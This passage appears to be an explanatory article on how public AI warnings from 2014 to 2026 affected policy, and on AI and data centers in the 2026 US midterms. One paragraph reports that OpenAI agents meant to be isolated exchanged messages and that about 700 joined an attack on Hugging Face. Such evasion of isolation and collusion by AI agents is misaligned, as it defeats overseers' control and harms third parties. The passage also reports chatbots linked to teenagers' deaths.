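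Officials did almost nothing about existential risk within a year. Musk had suggested regulatory oversight but had not proposed a specific rule. In October 2016 the White House advised in a report on AI that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

The private response was larger. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in January 2015, and he helped found OpenAI that December. These warnings may therefore have contributed more to the founding of OpenAI, which later alarmed people itself, than to any law.

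### The letter and the statement of 2023

Specialists and public figures signed two warnings together in 2023. In the March pause letter, they asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Gates signed the extinction statement two months later, along with Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

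After this, critics could no longer say that only people who didn't understand AI were worried. But the famous names also caused trouble for the pause letter. The first published list of signatories included false signatures, one of them in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Musk was setting up his own AI company at about the time he signed.

No major laboratory paused, but politicians responded. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the European Union's AI law answered the letter. They thought some of it alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked for an international summit. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded publicly to the extinction statement soon after it appeared, and about a week later announced the summit at Bletchley Park. By the end of the year Britain and the United States had each announced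 an AI safety institute. President Biden had also ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this the signatories caused. Governments would have had to take up the subject anyway because of ChatGPT, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had testified to the Senate two weeks before the statement. Still, Sunak and the European legislators referred to the warnings directly, which is better evidence of their influence than timing alone. Sunak had also met the heads of the three laboratories the week before they signed. The episode resembles what Gormley called board room politics, in which insiders settle an issue without the public.

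### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues charted worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were still very low. The Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them.

Searches for "AI suicide" rose when the press reported the deaths of a man in Belgium (April 2023), 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida (October 2024) and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California (August 2025). Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the reports about Raine, then also rose. Searches for "AI extinction" had a small peak that month, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the same surge of interest.

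The charts probably exaggerate the contrast. Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart at 100 and scales everything else to it instead of giving the number of searches, so one large surge can make the other lines look like zero. Someone who had just read about the pause letter might also have searched for "Elon Musk AI letter" instead of "AI extinction". The data end within weeks of the reports about Raine, so they can't show whether the interest in regulation lasted. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and do not necessarily predict sustained mobilisation.

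Setzer's case suggests that a warning needs more than a victim. He was even younger than Raine, and his mother had sued Character.AI, the company that made the chatbot, but searches for "AI regulation" hardly changed. Searches are also a poor measure of whether a warning has reached officials, since governments took several steps on existential risk in 2023, when hardly anyone was searching for the subject.

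### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, is by two specialists, the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But they wrote it for the general public, and the publisher advertised it with praise from non-specialists such as the actor Stephen Fry and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Some reviewers found the argument worth taking seriously, and others, including *New Scientist*'s, rejected it.

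The book proposes an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, which governments would enforce by monitoring advanced computer chips. A year later, no government had adopted such an agreement.

The book probably did not prompt either of two policy events on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after it came out. California's governor signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans, but the legislature had passed it three days before the book's publication. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for federal testing of advanced AI, including tests for loss of control, but senators rarely write a bill of that kind in two weeks.

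The remedy may have limited the book's effect on legislators. A state senator who finds the argument convincing can't negotiate a treaty with China, and smaller measures, such as publishing safety plans, would not prevent the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

### Matt Shumer's essay

Matt Shumer, who runs the company behind the AI writing assistant HyperWrite, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February 2026. Fanpage.it's *Cosa dice il saggio virale sull'IA*, an Italian article, says that 80 million people read it in two days. @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives 80 million as the number of views. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it.

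Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when most people were ignoring reports of a new virus. He wrote that AI now did most of his technical work and that other office jobs would be next. The Indian Express' *‘This is much bigger than Covid’* quotes him as saying that he had "almost no influence" over what was coming and that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies were shaping the future.

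Readers also had reason to doubt him because in 2024 he had announced an AI model whose results independent testers could not reproduce. He later apologised. Some readers thought he was exaggerating, according to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*. He replied that he hadn't written the essay to scare people, and that they had a right to know even if there was only a small chance he was right. He admitted using AI to help write it but said the ideas were all his own.

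As @IT summarises it, Shumer's advice to readers was to pay for the best AI tools, practise with them for an hour a day, prepare for a possible loss of income and reconsider their children's education. Research on fear appeals suggests that warnings are more effective when they include steps people can take themselves, as his did, although someone who sells an AI product benefits from the first two steps. But the advice gave legislators nothing to do, and alarmed readers could follow all of it without contacting an official.

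### The pope's encyclical

On 25 May 2026 the Vatican released *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching). He called for robust regulation of AI and urged developers to work for the common good instead of profit, according to PBS NewsHour's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026). Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports his fear that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and reduces people to data.

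The pope's authority is moral rather than technical, but Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) report in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death’* that a specialist, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah, attended the presentation.

American officials mostly welcomed the parts of the encyclical that fitted their own plans. Vice President JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, called it "profound", according to AFP's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Roundup*, reports that he endorsed the pope's concerns about warfare in a speech to Air Force graduates and told them that humans must make decisions over life and death. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, welcomed the call to protect minors and mentioned a law against non-consensual sexual images that Congress had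 already passed. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, praised the concern for human dignity but rejected the remedy. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026) quotes him asking how people could stop a government with power over AI from using it to censor and surveil them.

Scanlon reports that, in a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov a few days later, 61% of Americans agreed with the pope that AI can do good if it respects human dignity, and 83% agreed that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain. There was no earlier poll with the same questions, so the results don't show that he persuaded anyone. He was also the most popular public figure in the survey, which may have made people readier to agree with him.

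On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. The newsletter Letters from Leo, in *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, presented this as a sign of the encyclical's influence. But the White House had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May, four days before the encyclical's release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical. The main change described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* weakened the order by cutting the review period from 90 days to 30. The pope may have encouraged Trump to revive the order, but there is no direct evidence of this. Participation is also voluntary (PBS NewsHour, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary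 federal vetting*, 2026), which falls short of the robust regulation the pope had asked for.

### Chatbots and children

Legislators responded much faster to journalists and bereaved parents in the summer of 2025. On 14 August Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. On 26 August Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and *The New York Times* published a long account of their son's conversations with ChatGPT.

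In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed their chatbots' effects on young people. Raine's father and Setzer's mother testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September, the day *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. In October California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for suicidal users. A state senator had introduced the bill that January, so the reports about Raine did not prompt it, though they may have helped it pass. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that other states followed. Congress had yet to act.

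Members of Congress introduced many bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate had still not voted on it when Hinduja (2026) wrote about it in August in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a bill by John Curtis and Adam Schiff, and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes one by Andy Kim and Jon Husted. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) covers three more that the Senate Commerce Committee approved on 5 August.

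| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress by 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban minors from AI companions and make companies verify users' ages | Judiciary Committee approved it |
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz, Schatz | Require family accounts, parental consent for teenagers and the most protective settings by default | Commerce Committee approved it |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey | Stop chatbots keeping minors' data for over 30 days unless parents agree | Commerce Committee approved it |
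| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | Duckworth | Examine and address the risks of toys with AI | Commerce Committee approved it |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Curtis, Schiff | Set federal rules on chatbot safety, privacy and parents' control | Introduced in June |
| Companion chatbot bill | Kim, Husted | Stop chatbots encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with children | Introduced in July |

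None of the six had become law by then, almost a year after the reports about Raine. The House had passed a package on children's online safety in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) notes that the Senate had different versions of some of the measures. The main dispute was over the Kids Online Safety Act, which deals mostly with social media and similar platforms. Biometric Update's *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* reports that the act's sponsors rejected the House's removal of a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to avoid harming children. The reporting on chatbots had led to hearings, an inquiry and state laws, but Congress was still arguing over the details of its legislation.

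One reason for the speed is that proposals were already available in what Kingdon calls the policy stream. Legislators had spent years on children and social media, and had staff, draft language and organised parents to call on. In the committee's release, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (EIN Presswire), its chairman, Ted Cruz, thanked the parents who attended. The harm is also familiar to many families. In a national study, Hinduja and a colleague found that nearly half of teenagers who used conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience, though this could be as mild as misinformation. Downs's cycle describes problems that most people do not suffer from, so public interest in this one may last longer if so many families have some experience of it.

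Trippenbach and colleagues hoped that anger over such deaths would lead to measures that also help against catastrophic risks, such as compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability. They also feared that legislators would stop at age restrictions. The bills mostly contain these narrower measures, such as family accounts, age checks and limits on data. Some provisions go a little further, such as the GUARD Act's penalties, which federal and state attorneys general could enforce. The issue has also united groups that disagree about most other things. EIN Presswire's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Federation of Teachers and the America First Policy Institute among the CHATBOT Act's supporters, along with Encode AI, which had also campaigned for California's SB 1047. Such an alliance could help with a later bill on catastrophic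 risks, though there is no sign yet that it has.

### A comparison with *The Day After*

People often cite *The Day After* as a vivid warning that changed policy. The American network ABC broadcast the film to about 100 million people on 20 November 1983. It follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. Its director, the novelist Nicholas Meyer, had no background in nuclear strategy.

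Trippenbach and colleagues say the film affected both opinion and policy. They cite a 1989 study by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, but it looked at viewers' attitudes to nuclear war, so it can't show an effect on policy. Even the effect on opinion seems to have been small. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. Many viewers may already have been as worried as they were going to be. In June 1982 about a million people had demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York, and in May 1983 the House had passed a resolution calling for a freeze on them.

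The argument about the film's effect on policy is mainly about President Reagan, who saw it at Camp David that October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, and some people trace the treaty back to that evening. Meyer has dismissed as a myth the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram saying the film had played a part.

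Reagan had other reasons to change course. He had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, military officials briefed him that same autumn on the American plan for nuclear war, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Within a year of the broadcast, Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in a speech. But days after the film aired, his government had also begun deploying new nuclear missiles in West Germany.

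Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press a similar story about AI. He said that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in 2023 about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about. Reed also said Biden was already concerned, and the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies that July. In both cases, a president with experts to advise him saw a film about a danger he already took seriously, so it is hard to tell what the film added.

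### Whether non-specialists deserve to be believed

Non-specialists usually can't check the claims they pass on, and their fame can spread a bad argument as widely as a good one. But they often only repeat what specialists have told them. Hawking, for example, wrote with Russell, and Gates signed a statement that Hinton and Bengio had signed. If Hinton's estimate of the danger deserves attention, it deserves just as much when a film star repeats it correctly.

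Shumer's essay relayed research on AI with mixed accuracy. He cited METR, a research organisation that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. According to @IT's summary, he put the figure at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and said it was doubling roughly every seven months. Both claims agree with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which gives 320 minutes for that model and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. But he put the figure for a year earlier at about ten minutes, whereas METR gives 60 minutes for a model released in February 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, also objected that Shumer had left out that METR's figures are for tasks a model completes only half the time. Others can add errors when they repeat a warning, as @IT did by dating Claude Opus 4.5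 to 2023, two years too early.

Shumer therefore described the trend correctly but overstated how reliable the models were, and readers could not have known this from the essay alone.

A warning can quote an expert accurately and still mislead if it gives only one side of a dispute. Shumer repeated the forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and added that many people in the industry thought this conservative. But when AI Impacts asked researchers when every occupation could be automated, their answers implied a date many decades away. The questions are different, but a reader who knew only Amodei's forecast would expect much more agreement than there is.

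Non-specialists deserve to be heard on what people should value. How much human judgement to give up in war is a moral question, and a pope has thought about such questions at least as much as an engineer has. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the pope's concern with everyday experience as an alternative to Congress's attention to extinction. But his encyclical also makes factual claims, such as that AI systems do not feel joy or pain. Most Americans agree, but philosophers and scientists who study consciousness have not settled whether future systems could feel them.

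The speaker's expertise may matter more to critics than to readers. Brodeur and colleagues found that a text had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a news outlet. But a legislator who wants to reject a warning can point out that it came from a celebrity, so it helps when non-specialists name the specialists whose warnings they relay.

### What the successful warnings have in common

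The reports on chatbots had an identifiable victim, a company to blame, a remedy that legislators could write into a bill, and senators willing to sponsor it. Most of the other warnings lacked at least two of these features. Even so, the features may not be a reliable recipe for getting a warning onto the policy agenda.

| Warning | Victim | Culprit | Remedy | Official sponsor | What officials did within a year |
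|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Musk and Gates, 2014–15 | None yet | None | Vague call for oversight | None | Almost nothing |
| Pause letter, 2023 | None yet | AI laboratories | Six-month pause | European legislators, in part | No pause, but a call for a summit |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | None yet | None | None | Sunak | Summit, safety institutes, executive order |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | None yet | AI laboratories | International halt | None for the halt | No halt |
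| Shumer's essay, 2026 | Office workers, mostly in future | None | Personal preparation | None | Nothing clearly due to it by October 2026 |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026 | Groups, not individuals | Developers who put profit first | Robust regulation | Praise, but no sponsor | Nothing clearly due to it by October 2026 |
| Reports on chatbots, 2025 | Raine, Setzer | OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta | Age checks, parental controls | Senators of both parties | Hearing, inquiry, state laws, federal bills |
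| *The Day After*, 1983 | Fictional | None | None | None | Missile deployment, a softer speech |

The extinction statement is an exception to this pattern. It had no victim, culprit or specific remedy, but governments did more after it than after any other warning about existential risk in the table. A powerful sponsor and the right signatories seem to have been enough, at least to bring about a summit and new institutes, which impose little on anyone.

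Having all four features does not guarantee success either. The Kids Online Safety Act had a finished text, was supported by grieving parents and targeted unpopular companies. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. By August 2026 it had 75 Senate co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast, but was still not law.

A larger problem is that people who look for such recipes usually start with warnings that worked. Suppose journalists publish 200 warnings, 180 of which describe an identifiable victim, and a tenth of the warnings with a victim and a tenth of those without lead to a law. Then 18 of the 20 successful warnings, or 90%, describe a victim. Someone who studied only the successes would conclude that describing a victim helps a warning succeed. In this example it makes no difference, because 90% of the failed warnings describe a victim too.

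The eight cases in the table include failures, but they are all famous, so they leave out the many warnings that nobody noticed. Knowing that a law followed also makes it easy to see a "ready remedy" in a case. A better study would choose the warnings before anyone knew the results, for example by including every warning that reached a certain number of readers in a given month. Researchers who did not know the outcomes would then record the features of each warning, and others would check after a year what officials had done.

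Predictions would also help. When an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September 2026, the writer Claire Berlinski predicted, in a note introducing Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, that it would have no effect in Congress. By September 2027 it should be possible to check whether she was right.

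## AI in the 2026 United States midterm elections

AI became a campaign issue across the United States in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when voters chose a new House, a third of the Senate and many governors. Most of the argument was about data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Warnings about a loss of human control were also unusually prominent that summer, and some came from inside the AI companies. There is little sign that these warnings decided many votes.

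### How local disputes became a national issue

Electricity costs had already been a key issue in the November 2025 elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia, and Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's utilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025), an Associated Press report, says that Georgia Power had raised bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month for a typical household. Data centers were only one cause, since utilities were also modernising the grid and protecting it against extreme weather. Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with data centers in mind.

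By the following August, the disputes had spread so widely that candidates of both parties were abandoning data center projects their own leaders had courted for years, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found candidates' online posts about data centers were mostly positive in 2024 and markedly negative by 2026. Republicans were more negative than Democrats, even though President Trump supported building the centers. The complaints were about electricity costs, land, water and how few jobs data centers provide.

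Texas had one of the sharpest reversals. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and that officials then shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only", promised a moratorium of her own and won.

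Concerns about jobs appeared on both sides of the dispute over data centers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represented voters' fear that AI would replace them. But construction unions wanted the building work. Levy reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that union members often went to crowded council meetings to answer complaints that company executives rarely faced in person.

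### Warnings from inside the industry

While candidates argued about water and power, people in the AI industry were warning about the technology itself. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Also in July, employees of AI laboratories published a warning letter. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments.

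Seventeen days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Given the timing, the summer's events plausibly influenced it, though the White House had already set up voluntary security reviews of new models in June.

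These warnings seem to have had much less effect on the public. Fear that AI could get out of control had barely changed in Reuters/Ipsos polls, and most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack, which involved 700 agents. Voters who missed that news would still have seen their electricity bills.

### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, who also report that 76% would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that over half of voters considered them a major factor, and adds that they were "not the most crucial issue". In the states for which CBS published results, majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas all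 opposed new data centers. American networks have long pooled their exit polling, so the two sets of results may come from the same interviews and should not count as independent confirmation.

Other concerns were much more widespread. CBS News reported on election night that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of AI, notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as these.

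News reports variously describe the exit poll item as "data centers", "AI data centers" and "AI and data centers". Under any of these wordings, "crucial" could be the answer of a voter who fears human extinction, one who objects to a noisy data center nearby, or one who likes AI but thinks technology companies should pay for their own power lines. The 56% therefore doesn't measure worry about existential risk, and it may overstate worry about AI of any kind.

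Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) covered AI and local data centers in separate questions. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, with 44% of registered voters saying it was very important to their vote. But 61% said they disliked leaders supporting data centers near voters' homes, and only 8% liked it.

In surveys cited by Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and by Cato, AI ranked low when pollsters asked for a single top issue or compared several issues, as it had in earlier polls. The questions in the table are paraphrases.

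| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, in Nazzaro and Frazin | How much did data centers matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| CBS News exit poll | How much did government corruption matter to your vote? | About 90% a major factor |
| Pew Research Center, October | How important is each issue to your vote? | AI very important to 44%, the economy to 84% |
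| NBC poll, October, in Reason | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centers |
| *New York Times*/Siena poll, October, in Cato Institute | What matters most in deciding your vote for Congress? | Under 1% AI and data centers |
| Gallup poll, in Cato Institute | How do 11 issues compare? | AI and data centers 10th |

Christian Britschgi, who wrote the *Reason* article, thinks the 3% who named data centers is more impressive than it looks. He argues that nobody would have named them in 2024. He adds that the largest group in the NBC poll chose the cost of living, which includes electricity bills, so some of those voters may have been thinking of data centers too.

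People's reasons for opposing data centers suggest, however, that utility bills were not the main complaint. In August 2026, a team of survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the team's article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28% of respondents mentioned damage to the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% utility costs, and 13% a broad distrust of AI or its industry. The article quotes only one respondent from this last group, who asked for better regulation and proof of safety before AI is deployed on a massive scale. A few respondents may have been thinking of catastrophe, but the category is too broad to show how many.

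Some voters who didn't mention AI may still have been reacting to it. CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed a local data center, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Cato puts the share who thought AI would hurt society at 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. People who see no benefit in AI have less reason to put up with a data center's noise, so dislike of AI and dislike of data centers probably reinforce each other.

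### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

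The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation.

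In the general election, Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million on safe seats. Winning a safe seat may earn a legislator's gratitude, but it doesn't show that the spending persuaded voters. The most the group spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

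Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI, so voters who saw them would not necessarily have learned that it was at stake. The groups presumably chose whatever topics would help elect sympathetic legislators. Their spending shows how much AI companies and their critics care about the next Congress, but it is very little evidence of how much voters care about AI.

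Candidates and other groups spent far more on ads that did mention data centers. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) puts the total at over $45 million between January and early September. By the end of the campaign, spending had reached more than $380 million on television alone, and Democrats had outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press report. The two counts may not cover the same races, but the size of the increase suggests that most of the money was spent in the last two months. An ad that mentions data centers may be mainly about taxes or the cost of living, so not all of this money was spent on AI as an issue.

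### Candidates and ballot measures

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, came closest to warning voters about extinction. He called AI the most important issue of the campaign and wanted a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level federal agency to regulate AI. Guardrails Alliance, a group that favours regulation, supported him, and he won. But as Curi notes, he tied AI explicitly to jobs and affordability, and he was a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats. Nobody has separated the effect of his position on superintelligence from the effects of these other factors.

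Several other candidates had a record on AI. Scott Wiener, who ran for the House in San Francisco, had sponsored both SB 1047 and the California law that made developers publish safety plans. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel had sponsored what Curi calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill.

James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, said data centers appealed as an issue because they combined worries about living costs, corruption, AI and the government's failure to set limits on it, according to Tom's Guide's *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election winners*. His narrower plan would end tax deals for technology companies, make them pay for new power infrastructure, require cooling systems that use less water and let communities decide whether they wanted a data center. None of these measures would restrict what an AI model can do or how a company tests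 it.

Voters in various towns and counties also decided 41 narrower ballot measures, most of them for bans, pauses or stricter zoning. They took the restrictive side in 40, according to Stan, or in 39, according to *Reason*. Ohio accounted for 21 of those that passed. The proposals ranged from outright bans to rules about which permits a developer needs, and the 41 include a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised, so these votes aren't a random sample of American opinion. Still, such lopsided results are hard to explain if opponents were only telling pollsters what sounds right, because these voters knew their answer would become a local rule.

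### What the result meant

Many accounts treated the election as a verdict on AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reported an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in closely fought areas. Climate Power, the environmental campaign group that commissioned the poll, wants politicians to believe this result, and a party that is ahead on almost every issue will be ahead on data centers too.

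A general swing against the governing party better explains the congressional results. Trump's approval rating was 38%, lower than in his first term, and most voters disapproved of his tariffs and of the war with Iran. CBS News called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* describes a survey of more than 100,000 voters in which young, Hispanic, Black, moderate and poorer voters moved towards the Democrats. AI is not needed to explain a shift on that scale. Stan also reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including those on the side of regulation.

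Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, which also counts against the first reading. Britschgi attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers as well, so the subject no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try a new subject, which would make the ads look ineffective even if they had helped.

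The August survey provides the best evidence that data centers changed some votes. Among people who opposed a local data center, 48% planned to support the Democrat for the House and 25% the Republican. Part of that gap arises because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be opponents (76% compared with 52%). After the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, opponents were still more likely to support Democrats. But some voters may have chosen a Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

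The ballot measures on data centers look more like a dispute about land use than a vote on AI risk, with residents opposing a large industrial site nearby as they might oppose a landfill. The opposition is partly about AI, since views of AI and of data centers were closely linked in the exit poll. But someone who votes against a data center in her county has not expressed a view on whether a company should train a more powerful model elsewhere.

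The evidence suggests that a large swing occurred mainly for reasons other than data centers, which added a modest and uncertain amount in some races. It supports only a loose mandate for politicians to be less accommodating to the AI industry, and none on existential risk.

### What governments did

Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI by election day, but California, Illinois and New York had laws on some aspect of AI. New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, was due to take effect in January 2027. State and federal action on catastrophic risks had consisted mostly of disclosure rules like these and voluntary commitments.

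Officials changed course on data centers before the votes were counted. Abbott paused permits. David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent took a harder line. He then supported one, along with an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and won the election. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, found that in the 34 races for governor that the Associated Press had called, 32 winners favored tighter rules for data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

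The winners would not take office until January 2027, so the first responses came from industry and sitting politicians. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a list of commitments to communities near its data centers and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Trump threatened to penalise American companies that built data centers abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the local results justified a national ban.

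Democrats had won both houses of Congress, but Trump could still veto their bills. Cato therefore expected little federal action on AI in general, but saw more room for agreement on privacy, or on chatbots and children. It expected states to do more, after two legislative sessions in which state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills.

### Which links held

Public alarm about data centers did lead to policy, although few voters considered them the most important issue. One reason is that voters decide a ballot measure separately from other issues, so they can support a pause on building even if they care more about the price of groceries. Another is that opinion was so one-sided that a politician who supported a local data center would offend far more voters than she pleased. That gave her good reason not to support one, even if almost none of those voters considered it their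 top issue. Opponents also had a solution available, because American towns and counties already control what companies may build on their land.

Most voters worried about AI's effect on jobs, and candidates talked about it, but the concern led to much less action. None of the ballot measures dealt with employment, and a county can refuse a building permit far more easily than it can protect accountants from losing work to software.

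Warnings about existential risk reached the White House separately, through company insiders, and led to an accord that the companies can ignore. Voters played little part in this. El-Sayed's victory will encourage some campaigners because it shows that a candidate can propose a ban on superintelligence and still win a competitive state, though it isn't evidence that the proposal won him votes.

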